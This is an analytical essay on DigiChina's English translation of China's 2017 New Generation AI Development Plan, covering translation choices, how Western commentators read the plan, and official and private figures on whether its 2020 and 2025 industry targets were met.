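# DigiChina's 2017 Translation of China's New Generation AI Development Plan: Its Readings and the Fate of the Targets

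## The 2017 plan and its translation into English

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP) on July 20, 2017. The plan sets targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 and covers research, industry, public services, policing, defense and law. On August 1, four analysts of Chinese technology policy published a full English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). DigiChina, a project that translates and explains Chinese technology policy, was then just starting up at New America, a think tank in Washington, and is now at Stanford University. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute later republished the translation. The OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, an entry in its database of AI policies, uses the same word as the translation in saying that China is to become the "primary" center for AI innovation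 by 2030.

### A guiding document

The State Council issued the plan as notice No. 35 of 2017. The Chinese text, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), appeared on the government website gov.cn and in issue 22 of that year's State Council Gazette. It opens with a short cover note in which the State Council lists the recipients (provincial-level governments, and the ministries and agencies of the central government) and tells them in one sentence to implement the plan conscientiously. DigiChina's version leaves the note out. This is a small loss, but the note is the quickest way to see that the plan is an instruction from the top of the government to the levels below.

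Li Meng, a vice minister at the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), presented the plan to reporters the next day. In the transcript from the State Council Information Office (2017), Li calls it a "guiding document" (指导性文件) and the country's first systematic one on AI. China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, classes it as government policy and lists it as valid. The plan is not a statute, and missing one of its targets does not break any law.

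In the plan, the State Council asks for more public money for AI but doesn't give a sum. The chapter on resources begins with an instruction to officials to make full use of the funds and facilities they already have. Existing government investment funds are to back suitable projects, and the drafters hoped companies and venture capital would add more money.

The targets are aims rather than forecasts. The last chapter calls for ministries to divide up the tasks, set schedules, hold annual and mid-term reviews, and adjust the plan as the technology develops. In their introductory note, the translators called the plan "aspirational", which seems right.

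Officials learn from a plan like this where the leadership wants effort to go, and they respond with plans of their own. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) followed with a three-year plan that had nearer and more measurable goals, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The Ministry of Education wrote one for universities, translated by CSET as *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, and says at the start that it did so to implement notice No. 35. Local governments compete to show results too. Jeffrey Ding, in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), found that agencies, companies and local governments also used the plan to pursue their own interests.

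### Why the science ministry wanted it

The government already had a three-year plan for AI from May 2016, which CSET translated as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. It encouraged companies to put AI into smart homes, self-driving cars, wearables and robots. Li's account of the 2017 plan starts in July 2016, when Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's national academies proposed a major state science program for AI. The leadership took up the idea quickly, and MOST, the National Development and Reform Commission (the main economic planning agency) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering wrote the draft under Vice Premier Liu Yandong. Several hundred experts took part, some of them from companies. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership body, and an executive meeting of the State Council both approved the plan.

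MOST probably had its own reasons as well. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo et al., 2017), the essay that the translators published alongside their text, described MOST as a waning ministry that saw AI as a way to stay relevant. It based this on the plan's arrangements. The drafters tied AI to nearly every other science and technology program and placed the office that carries out the plan inside MOST. They also gave overall coordination to a leading group for science and technology reform, which sometimes competes with the party's group for cybersecurity and "informatization".

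MOST also had a program to run. In August 2016 the government had launched 15 science "megaprojects" reaching to 2030, none of them on AI. MOST announced only in May 2017 that "AI 2.0" would become the sixteenth. Elsa Kania, one of the four translators, recounted this in an op-ed for the magazine The Diplomat, which CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, excerpted on its website. This doesn't prove a motive, and Li naturally described the plan as the result of scientists advising the leadership. But the two accounts are compatible, since the academicians asked for a big science program and MOST runs such programs.

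### The three steps

The targets come in three steps. The wording below follows the Chinese where the English versions are loose.

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of technology | AI technology and applications in step with the advanced world level | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Theory, technology and applications at a world-leading level overall; China a (or the) main world center of AI innovation |
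| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
| Laws and ethics | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas | First system of laws, ethical norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI safety | A more complete system of laws, ethical norms and policies |

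All the yuan figures are minimums. To get from each minimum to the next, the core industry has to grow by about 22% a year between 2020 and 2025 and by about 20% a year between 2025 and 2030. The related industries have to grow by 38% a year in the first five years, but by only 15% a year after that. The State Council's English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), gives the core industry's 2030 target of one trillion yuan as $147.8 billion.

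The plan does not precisely define the core industry. When a reporter asked which industries the government had in mind, Li described three layers: new fields such as facial recognition, robots and virtual reality; traditional industries that AI upgrades; and companies that adopt AI in their own operations. This description gives a fair idea of the ambition but is too imprecise to use for statistics.

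In the technology row, China is to draw level by 2020, some (部分) technologies and applications are to lead the world by 2025, and AI is to lead overall (总体) by 2030. DigiChina's version of the 2030 goal omits "overall", as does the other full translation discussed here, the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). Without the word, the goal reads as if China had to be ahead in every area of AI. The summary at China Justice Observer translates it as "generally".

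Alongside these ambitions, the State Council frankly listed China's weaknesses. China lacked major original results. Research institutes and companies had not built product ecosystems or supply chains with international influence, research lacked systematic forward planning, and the supply of top talent fell far short of demand. Infrastructure, regulation and technical standards also needed work. The State Council also wrote that the gap with developed countries was "fairly large" (差距较大) in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment, high-end chips, materials, components and software. DigiChina merges this with the point about original results, saying only that China lacks major original results in those areas and omitting the size of the gap. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs (FLIA) keeps the two points separate, but its "huge gaps" overstates the original.

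At the briefing, Li placed China in the world's first tier, then went through much the same list and said that, compared with foreign companies, Chinese ones most lacked top people. When a reporter from Phoenix Television asked whether the plan was a challenge to American dominance, Li answered that the government had not issued it to challenge any country.

### How the English text came about

DigiChina's first work dates from the same month as the plan. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, Webster, who now leads the project, says it began informally among people at various think tanks, consultancies and universities who wanted to make Chinese laws and official language understandable to non-specialists. They then approached New America, which later announced $250,000 for the project from the Ethics and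 Governance of AI Initiative, a joint venture of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab. By then, 12 scholars from 10 organizations had contributed.

Four people translated the AIDP: Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Webster (then at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center), Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Kania. John Costello, a fellow at New America, commented on the draft.

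The translators annotated lightly. In a short introductory note, they give their names, take responsibility for errors and invite corrections. Square brackets in the text mark words they supplied, usually a subject that Chinese can leave out, such as "[China]" or "[which]". They added one footnote, on "Hegaoji", the nickname of an older state program for electronic components, high-end chips and basic software. The Chinese text explains the nickname in a parenthesis; the translators moved the explanation to the footnote and added which older plan the program belongs to. Their analysis is in the separate essay. They don't note anywhere in the translation that a phrase could be read in more than one way.

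New America's *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the original PDF, has been retitled once. In October 2018 Webster changed "Next Generation" to "New Generation" to match DigiChina's other work, leaving the rest of the text unchanged except for an e-mail address. "New" is the better translation. The Chinese title has 新一代, "new generation", while the drafters used 下一代, "next generation", for supercomputers and social networks of the future. Li's explanation at the briefing also supports "new". The "new generation" was AI that had already arrived, built on big data with some ideas from brain science. It was distinct from the previous sixty years of AI and from a humanlike "strong AI" that Li said most experts expected around 2050. One of DigiChina's section headings still translates 新一代 as "next-generation", and copies with the old title remain in circulation.

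When New America announced the grant, it credited DigiChina with the first complete English translation. The other obvious candidate is FLIA's translation, by Flora Sapio, Weiming Chen and Adrian Lo of the foundation. The only date on its first page is the State Council's own, July 8, 2017, so it is unclear from the document whether the translation came out before or after August 1. DigiChina may well have been first, but the claim is too uncertain to rely on. FLIA's translators included the cover note, which DigiChina's left out.

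FLIA's English is rougher in most places, but it is clearer than DigiChina's on the 2020 target. DigiChina translates that target as the core industry exceeding 150 billion yuan "and exceeding 1 trillion RMB as driven by the scale of related industries". A reader could take this to mean that the core industry itself would pass a trillion, driven by related industries. In the Chinese, the core industry drives the related industries (带动相关产业), and the trillion refers to their scale. FLIA's "drive the scale of related industries more than 1 trillion yuan" is clumsy but conveys this clearly. DigiChina's figures for 2025 and 2030 are clear.

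### "The primary" or "a major" center

DigiChina translates the plan's 2030 goal as China becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center". FLIA translates it as "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world". *State Council Releases AI Development Plan*, by the US trade group USITO, describes the goal as "a major AI innovation center in the world", and the government's English summary as only "a global innovation center in this field".

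The Chinese phrase is 世界主要人工智能创新中心, which is word for word "world", *zhuyao*, "artificial intelligence", "innovation center". Chinese has no articles, and a noun like "center" has the same form whether there is one or several. *Zhuyao* (主要) can mean "main" or "principal", but also "major". A translator into English therefore has to choose between "the primary" center, which means there is one top center and it is in China, and "a major" center, which puts China in a group that could easily include the United States.

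Both uses of 主要 occur elsewhere in the plan. The phrase 世界主要发达国家, which starts with the same two words, appears near the beginning, and DigiChina translates it as "the world's major developed countries", clearly meaning more than one. In the 2025 goal, AI is to become the 主要动力 of industrial upgrading, which DigiChina translates as "the main driving force". The first parallel is closer in wording, but the second is closer in meaning because it also describes what something should become. The neighboring goals for 2030 don't settle which use is intended. China is to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology, which sounds like first place, but also to have an "important impact" on international research, which doesn't.

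"A major" therefore looks at least as good as "the primary", and maybe a little better, because a drafter who wanted to rule out equals could have chosen a stronger word such as 首要 (*shouyao*, "foremost"). The government's summary adds less support than it seems to, because it is a news item whose writer dropped *zhuyao* altogether.

Wording close to "primary" appeared in Chinese state media as well as in American writing. *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* (Wang, 2017), a July 21 report from the state broadcaster CGTN that drew partly on Reuters, used "the world's premier AI innovation center." *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (Kania, 2017), published in The Diplomat before the joint translation appeared, used "premier global AI innovation center." The translators evidently treated "primary" and "premier" as interchangeable, since their August 1 essay uses each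 in a different place.

No China specialist seems to have disputed "primary" in print, but the translation was criticized on another point within days. The computer engineer Wei Dai commented on *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (fortyeridania, 2017), a post on the forum LessWrong that linked to the translators' essay. He had found errors in the translation and redone the section on supervising AI. His main complaint was that Chinese has a single word for "safety" and "security" (安全, *anquan*), and the translators had written "security" throughout that section, whatever the context. In Dai's version, the government wants an "AI safety supervision and evaluation system" and "AI safety certification", while DigiChina's version uses "security" for both. The same choice affects the 2025 target in the table above, where DigiChina has "AI security assessment and control capabilities" and FLIA has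 "safety" instead of "security".

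## How the plan was read in the United States and Europe, 2017 to 2021

### Headlines before the translation

Before DigiChina's translation came out on August 1, reporters had written that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2025. Caixin Global, the English service of a Beijing business publisher, ran *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* on July 21, the day after the State Council released the plan. Reuters' *China aims to become world leader in AI, challenges US dominance* (2017) gave the same year in its first sentence. It included the yuan targets for 2020 and 2025 but did not mention 2030.

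The plan's middle step calls for some technologies and applications to reach a world-leading level by 2025. Leading overall is the goal for 2030. Both outlets wrote that China would be "a" world leader by 2025, which is loose but defensible, since a country that leads in some technologies is a world leader of a sort. Further down, Caixin also got the steps about right, writing that China aimed to match the leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs in theory by 2025 and become "a major center" by 2030. It cited the research firm iiMedia, which put the industry at 15.2 billion yuan in 2017, so the 2020 target meant growing tenfold in three years.

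American worry about Chinese AI is older than the plan. Reuters noted that Washington was already preparing to scrutinize investments in AI more closely, for fear that China would acquire military technology. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Hoadley and Lucas, 2018), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, quotes Senator Ted Cruz warning at a November 2016 hearing that giving up leadership in AI to China or Russia could have grave implications for national security. After the plan was published, people like Cruz could cite it and the dates it set.

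### The translators' own reading

The essay that came with the translation has three parts, and the four authors don't quite agree with each other.

Rogier Creemers placed the plan in the context of how the Communist Party makes policy. The leadership first names the main tension of the period, which in 2017 was between the nation's high material needs and its lagging productivity. Officials then derive layers of smaller problems from it, which they must solve before the country can move to the next stage. AI was the newest tool for solving these problems. An older tool, "informatization" (bringing government and the economy online), had a mixed record. Internet access spread quickly and some companies did extremely well, but officials had neglected security and compatibility.

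In an essay with colleagues, Creemers wrote of the AI agenda, "It is not a moonshot." It lacked a single, clear objective like putting a person on the moon. The plan looked to him more like "a Santa's list of desiderata and objectives", with little about how to reach them except by spending money. He thought the drafters had included some phrases only to placate agencies whose consent they needed. But he warned against dismissing the plan, because drafting it had taken real political capital and considerable resources would follow. He also warned against reading it as a bid for world domination. He thought the leadership was mostly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an aging country, traffic in the big cities and the conduct of civil servants. Modernizing the military was one goal among others.

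Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, who argued that MOST was searching for relevance, expected private companies to develop the technology, because they had the data and could pay for the best people. Government scientists and planners had neither advantage. Triolo and Webster forecast that Chinese companies would be among the world leaders in several types of AI applications by 2030, though the plan might not be the reason.

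They also doubted that one nation could lead in "AI" as a whole. A Chinese company might process Chinese better than anyone else and still be unable to sell the same service in other languages. Self-driving cars need detailed maps, and countries have different rules about who may own them. This doubt is probably the most useful idea in the essay, because the 2030 goal is hard to judge without first deciding what counts as leading. They called the plan's attention to law and ethics "uncommonly foresighted", though they expected the rules to reflect China's own model of government.

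Elsa Kania was the most impressed by the plan. She wrote that China "may have the potential to lead the world" in AI and might overtake the United States in the process, though she hedged the claim heavily and gave no date. Her reason was that the plan contained an extensive and detailed agenda with significant funding. Creemers had seen little method in the same plan. Kania's point about funding is also weakened by the fact that the State Council named no sum.

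Kania also covered the issues that would most concern Washington. The Chinese government was encouraging companies to buy firms, invest and open laboratories abroad, and Chinese stakes in Silicon Valley start-ups were already fueling a debate about giving more power to the US committee that reviews foreign investment. The plan called for military-civil fusion, in which civilian and military institutions share advances, and for AI to support command decisions and defense equipment. She cautioned that transferring breakthroughs between the two sectors might not be straightforward.

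None of the four gave 2025 as the year China would lead. Readers who reached the translation through the essay had already seen an adequate warning about how to interpret it.

### Eric Schmidt's three dates

The best-known American summary of the plan came three months later, on November 1, 2017, when Eric Schmidt spoke at a CNAS summit on AI and security. Schmidt was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chaired a Pentagon advisory board on innovation. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he told the audience that he had read China's strategy and that it was "pretty simple", then reduced it to three clauses.

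| Schmidt's words | The plan's target | The difference |
|---|---|---|
| "By 2020 they will have caught up." | Technology and applications in step with the advanced world level | A fair paraphrase, except that an aim has become a forecast |
| "By 2025 they will be better than us" | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | "Some" is gone, and the comparison is now with the United States alone |
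| "by 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI" | World-leading overall; a (or the) main center of AI innovation; core industry over 1 trillion yuan | The yuan target is for the size of China's own industry, not its share of the world's |

The second clause differs most from the plan. A country that led in speech recognition and a few other fields while trailing in most would meet the 2025 target as written, but it would not be "better than us".

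All three clauses are in the future tense, as if they were predictions. Schmidt immediately added that the Chinese government had said this, so he was reporting its goals, if carelessly. He gave his own forecast later in the session, when an audience member asked how likely the United States was to remain dominant in five years. He assumed that the American lead would last through those years while China caught up extremely quickly. By the end the two might "possibly" be level, and he found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States. His own date for parity was therefore around 2022, two years later than the plan's.

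Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* did not make this distinction. The article introduced the three clauses as the plan's timeline but left out Schmidt's remark that the Chinese government had said so and his doubt that China would pull ahead within five years. Anyone who read only the headline would have taken 2025 as Schmidt's own considered prediction.

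Schmidt was arguing for a national strategy, more federal money for basic research and easier immigration for computer scientists, including Iranians. He compared the moment to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into founding NASA. Whether the country acted from fear or from a wish to lead, he said, "I don't care how we get there." A blunt version of the plan helped his argument, though that doesn't mean he distorted it deliberately. He seems to have been struck by the number of top Chinese computer scientists who came to watch Google's AlphaGo program play in Wuzhen that spring.

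A month later, CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a commentary of December 4, opened with Schmidt's "wake-up call" and still described the plan as announcing that China "would lead the world in AI technology by 2025". This wording also dropped the "a" used in the July headlines. The full translation had been free to read for four months by then. The commentary was more careful about the present, judging that China was not yet the overall leader but was close behind and catching up quickly.

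The 2025 reading predates the translation, so the translation can't have caused it. The transcript doesn't show that the translation was Schmidt's source either, because he didn't mention which version he had read. But publishing an accurate text did not stop an inaccurate summary from spreading among people who could easily have checked it.

### Calmer readings in early 2018

Several China specialists pushed back over the following months. In an op-ed for The Diplomat, excerpted in CNAS's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018), Kania wrote that people often "hyped and sensationalized" China's rise in AI, which could hide its real progress.

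Matt Sheehan gave the fullest account of how such a plan might work in *How China’s Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), written for MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy. He began by comparing the plan with China's high-speed railways, as many foreigners did. Central officials drew up the rail network, state-owned companies built most of it, and the government spent about $360 billion on 13,670 miles of track in a decade. In both cases the central government set an ambitious goal, but private companies were driving AI, and Beijing couldn't order a breakthrough the way it could order a railway line.

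By Sheehan's count, the strategic objectives, which foreign readers mostly discussed, take up 530 words in English, while the "focus tasks" take up 6,704. The tasks list hundreds of things the government would like to have, from brain-inspired chips to smart fisheries. Sheehan took up Creemers's joke about Santa's list but thought Creemers had underrated how useful such a list could be. A mayor can do little with an instruction to lead the world by 2030, but can pick an item from the list, pay for it and show it to superiors.

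The party promotes local officials partly on results, and the State Council's endorsement made AI a new way to stand out. Sheehan's examples included a branch of the Beijing police that could spend 2.75 million yuan on software to track people through security cameras, and a development zone in Nanjing that could put 8 billion yuan into a venture fund. He expected tens of billions of dollars of waste and corruption, and thought the leadership had accepted this as a tradeoff. Some parts of the effort, notably chips and military projects, were more centrally directed.

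The account fits the plan's text well, and the rush of local governments to publish their own AI plans supports it. Its weak point is the incentive, because the party doesn't publish its criteria for grading officials, as Sheehan acknowledged, so how much AI counted toward anyone's promotion is a guess. He expected the method to suit the economic targets, where subsidies and government orders can speed up the use of technology that already works. He was much less sure about scientific breakthroughs, since deep learning, the technique behind the AI boom, had come from a few researchers in a neglected area of the field.

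Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, another DigiChina essay, complained of "numerous unfounded reports" that China had already surpassed the United States or was leading globally. They countered that China had fewer than a dozen universities with advanced AI programs, compared with many dozens in the United States. China also had no serious competitor in graphics processors, the chips that companies use to train AI systems, and the one Chinese maker that the state chip fund had backed was about ten years behind. No Chinese company was among the world's ten biggest spenders on chip research.

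They also doubted how much the government was adding. In November 2017 MOST had named Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to a "national team" and given each a field, such as self-driving cars for Baidu. All four were already working in their assigned fields, and officials seemed keen to take the credit. Earlier national pushes on big data and the internet of things had faded. However, Triolo and Goodrich cited an estimate that China received 48% of the world's equity investment in AI in 2017, against 38% for the United States, which gave talk of a Chinese lead some basis in funding.

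In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published in March 2018, Jeffrey Ding tried to measure the overall gap in AI between China and the United States. He scored each country on hardware, data, research and algorithms, and commercial activity, using proxies for its share of the world total. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. China was ahead only in data. Some people argued that data mattered most, but Ding found that it would have to count more than four times as much as each of the other factors for the two countries to score equally. He called the index a first cut and asked readers to focus on the relative sizes of the scores more than their exact values. Even so, a two-to-one gap is hard to reconcile with the claim that China was "winning the AI arms race", one of four myths he set out to correct.

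China's AI push began before the State Council's plan, contrary to another of the myths. The city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan's release. Ding saw economic benefit as the main immediate motive behind the push, but he also wrote that the plan clearly showed China's wish to lead the world.

The specialists simplified the plan too. Sheehan summarized the 2030 goal as becoming "the clear world leader", and a table in Triolo and Goodrich's essay describes the plan as a roadmap for China to "dominate" the sector globally by 2030. Both descriptions are stronger than the Chinese text, but they give the correct year.

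### European readings

The European Commission, the EU's executive, gave China's plan one sentence in its strategy paper of April 25, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018). It said China was "targeting global leadership by 2030" and "making massive investments". The plan does set global leadership by 2030 as a target. The evidence for the investments is a footnote about a €1.7 billion technology park in Beijing, apparently the same park that Triolo and Goodrich had described two months earlier as not having major resources behind it.

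The Commission wanted public and private investment in AI across the EU to reach at least €20 billion by the end of 2020. Crediting this target to the Chinese plan would overstate its influence. European leaders had asked for a strategy in October 2017, and the Commission was at least as concerned about North America, where private investment in AI was several times Europe's.

Four young analysts who had met through a program at MERICS, a German institute for the study of China, thought the paper too timid. They responded in MERICS's *Europe's AI strategy is no match for China's drive for global dominance*, whose text is milder than its title. Like Sheehan, who had used the phrase to call for calm, they called the Chinese approach a "wish list". They expected it to waste vast resources and saw no guarantee of breakthroughs. But they admired the way it had set local governments competing with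 one another, and suggested that Europe could borrow tax incentives, cash rewards for researchers and easier visas.

Chivot and Castro (2019), in an opinion piece for Euronews, went further and wrote that China planned to "seize nothing less than global AI dominance". They were arguing with the Commission's research center, which had acknowledged the competition but didn't think Europe needed to win a race. A later MERICS report discussed AI ethics and governance, a side of the plan that most of the alarmed commentary ignored, and treated the plan as the point when the Chinese government began to set out its intentions in those areas.

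### Who used the translation

Hoadley and Lucas's briefing of April 2018 is the clearest evidence that the translation reached Congress. It cites the translation in its first footnote and again in the section on China, and Hoadley and Sayler kept the first citation in a later update. The 2018 briefing also cites a news story about Schmidt's "Sputnik moment" speech, so it referred members of Congress to both the translation and the speech.

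Hoadley and Lucas cited the text but made a serious mistake. They wrote that by 2030 China's investment in AI would be at a world-leading level, backed by more than $150 billion from the government. The State Council had set no such budget. The figure is almost certainly the target for what Chinese businesses in the core AI industry would produce, one trillion yuan, which was worth about $150 billion. DigiChina's English is clear on this point, so the translation did not cause the error. The error mattered because one of the briefing's questions for Congress was how much the United States should spend.

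Gregory Allen made better use of the translation in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), which he wrote after four trips to China in the second half of 2018. He cited it three times and named all four translators in his acknowledgments, along with others who did similar work. He estimated actual Chinese spending on AI, national and local, at tens of billions of dollars, but noted that the government didn't publish a total. Allen had come to believe that the usual American commentary was far from the facts. He also pointed out that Chinese government organizations routinely translated American reports on AI, and urged Washington to pay similar attention to Chinese documents.

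Other institutions redistributed the translation. A computer science site at Florida State University hosted New America's original PDF for a course in spring 2018. The US Air Force's reprint, the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words*, is undated, but its acknowledgments include Stanford's Cyber Policy Center as well as New America. According to DigiChina, Stanford joined the project in June 2019, so the reprint is probably no earlier than that. It shows that an Air Force institute thought its readers should have the full plan, but not that the plan changed anyone's mind. By October 2019 DigiChina was publishing a collection by 14 specialists on the "realities of state-led development", with articles on China's dependence on foreign technology and on whether an "AI winter" might be coming.

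The largest claim one could make for the plan's influence is that it shaped the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Schmidt chaired. NSCAI's *The Final Report*, which gave Congress the commission's recommendations in March 2021, presents a strategy for "winning the artificial intelligence era". The commission's view that China could soon overtake the United States drove much of the report, according to The Wire China's 2022 profile of Schmidt, *The Bridge Builder*. But the commissioners thought the United States could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all trade in technology, Xu Klein reported in the South China Morning Post.

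Schmidt is the obvious link between the plan and the commission, because he had been talking about the plan since 2017. By the time Vanian (2020) covered him for Fortune, he had dropped the early date and spoke instead of Americans looking back "in 10 or 20 years" and asking how they had missed it. But his alarm had other sources, including what he saw in Wuzhen and the success of Chinese programmers in coding contests. The plan may well have shaped the commission's thinking through him, though how much of that influence came from the DigiChina translation is guesswork.

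## How the 2020 and 2025 targets turned out

By official figures, China met its 2020 and 2025 targets for the size of its core AI industry, and in 2025 it also passed the 2030 target. These figures are less reliable than they appear, especially for 2020. The technology targets are harder to test because the State Council set no measure for them. China probably missed the 2020 technology target and met the easier half of the 2025 one. It had binding AI rules well before the end of 2025, though no general AI law.

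### The core industry on paper

The plan doesn't give a starting figure. iiMedia estimated the core industry at 15.2 billion yuan in 2017, so it had to grow by about 115% a year to reach 150 billion in 2020, compared with about 20% a year for the later targets. In mid-2019 the 2020 target looked out of reach. The Internet Society of China put the market at 33.9 billion yuan in 2018 and expected 71 billion in 2020, less than half the target, according to China Daily's *China's AI market to reach 71b yuan in 2020* (2019).

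Then the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, put the industry at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, twice the target. Xinhua Silk Road reported the figure in January 2021 and gave growth for 2020 as 15.1%, so CAICT's total for 2019 must have been about 263 billion. An industry can't grow from 15 billion to 263 billion in two years, so iiMedia and CAICT were evidently counting different things. On CAICT's count, the industry had passed the 2020 target at least a year early. Its growth in 2020 was only a little faster than the 12% that The Star's *China's AI industry scale exceeds US$40bil in 2020* (2021) gives for the world.

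MIIT itself was using a much lower count. Vice Minister Wang Zhijun said in September 2020 that the core industry had reached 51 billion yuan by the end of 2019, according to China Daily's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). That is a fifth of the 263 billion implied by CAICT's figures. In February 2023 the ministry said the sector had grown 700% between 2019 and 2022, Global Times reported. Growth at that rate would bring 51 billion yuan to about 408 billion in 2022, but it would bring CAICT's 263 billion to an implausible 2.1 trillion, so the ministry must still have been using the lower series.

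Growth of 700% in three years means doubling every year. At a steady pace, the industry would have reached about 102 billion yuan in 2020, a third short of the target. It seems unlikely, though possible, that the industry tripled in 2020 and slowed afterwards. The 2020 target was therefore either easily met or missed, depending on which official count one uses.

The core industry passed the 2025 target early, even on the lower series. Vice Minister Xu Xiaolan put it at 500 billion yuan in July 2023, as Ma (2023) reported in *China to accelerate AI industry policies*. CAICT estimated it at over 900 billion yuan for 2024, up 24%, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year*. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, announced that it had passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Caixin's *China Accelerates AI Push as Industry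 Surpasses 1.2 Trillion Yuan* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and above the 1 trillion yuan set for 2030.

Wei Wei, an MIIT official, repeated the 1.2 trillion figure at a conference in December 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The article does not give the year the figure covers. The minister had used the same number nine months earlier, so it is not evidence of growth during 2026.

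There is another break in the figures around 2023. *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, 2024) gives a figure, published in June 2024, of 578.4 billion yuan for the core industry in 2023, while CAICT's growth rate for 2024 implies about 730 billion. Either someone widened the definition or different organizations produced the two figures.

The research firm iResearch has its own, much lower series. The 2019 and 2020 figures and the 2025 forecast below come from its *2021年中国人工智能产业研究报告（Ⅳ）* (2022), and the later figures come from iResearch (2025).

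| Core industry, billion yuan | Target | Official and state-media figures | iResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | 51 (MIIT); about 263 (implied by CAICT) | 116 |
| 2020 | Over 150 | 303 (CAICT) | 159 |
| 2023 | | 578 (June 2024 report); about 730 (implied by CAICT) | About 214 (implied) |
| 2024 | | Over 900 (CAICT) | 270 |
| 2025 | Over 400 | Over 1,200 (MIIT and CAICT) | 487 (forecast from 2022) |

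### What "core" includes

Most of CAICT's total comes from products that use AI. TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025) reports 566.5 billion yuan for applications in 2024, driven by AI-equipped phones, computers and connected vehicles. Infrastructure accounted for 309.9 billion yuan, while models and the software frameworks for building them, which many people would consider AI proper, accounted for only 31.5 billion. The total depends heavily on whether CAICT counts the whole price of an AI phone or only the part that AI adds.

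A broad count is defensible. The 2017 plan's list of new AI industries includes robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. The official guide to AI standards, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), also lists applications as one of the AI industry's four layers, alongside foundations, frameworks and models.

Applications made up 55% of the 2025 total, according to China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026). Excluding them leaves about 540 billion yuan, which is still above the 400 billion target for 2025 but only about half of the 2030 target. Most of the remainder is the foundational layer of computing power and data, which grew by 59% in the year. Models and frameworks nearly tripled but were only 7% of the total.

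Private estimates are too far apart to show whether the 2025 target was met. iResearch's estimate of 269.7 billion yuan for 2024 was 30% below its forecast from two years earlier, partly because large models didn't fully meet business customers' needs and were expensive to deploy. The industry would have had to grow by 48% in a year to reach the 2025 target from that level. But iiMedia Research's *2024-2025年中国人工智能行业发展趋势研究报告* estimates 747 billion yuan for 2024 and forecasts over 1 trillion for 2025. iiMedia's very low estimate for 2017 had made the 2020 target look so hard to reach.

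CAICT belongs to the ministry responsible for the industry, so it has a stake in the figures it reports. By August 2026 it had led the drafting of two standards that define the AI sector and AI companies, to unify the statistics. Officials evidently had no agreed definition during the years covered by the 2020 and 2025 targets. The 2025 target was probably still met, since the official figure is well above it. The 2030 target was passed early only if the phones and cars are counted.

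### Related industries

The targets for related industries were 1 trillion yuan in 2020 and 5 trillion in 2025. No ministry seems to have published a figure to compare with either, but iResearch's 2022 report covers the hardware, software and services that customers buy along with AI products. It put these at 568.7 billion yuan in 2020, a little over half the target, and expected 1.74 trillion in 2025, about a third of that year's target.

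The plan's idea of industries that AI "drives" is probably wider than this, but a wider count soon becomes guesswork. Elsewhere in the same report, iResearch assumed that AI could cut waste and expand output by 1.6% across China's 110 trillion yuan economy, and got a benefit of 1.76 trillion. An assumption of about 4.5% would give 5 trillion. On the only narrow count available, China missed the 2020 target and was on course to miss the 2025 one, but the targets were too vague for this to mean much.

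The plan also set a target for AI to be the main driving force of industrial upgrading by 2025. Wei put the share of major manufacturers using AI at over 30% in December 2026. It's hard to call AI the main driving force when most large manufacturers aren't using it.

### Level with the world by 2020?

The 2020 technology target was for AI technology and applications *overall* (总体) to be in step with the advanced world level. It was broader than the 2025 target, which covered only some technologies.

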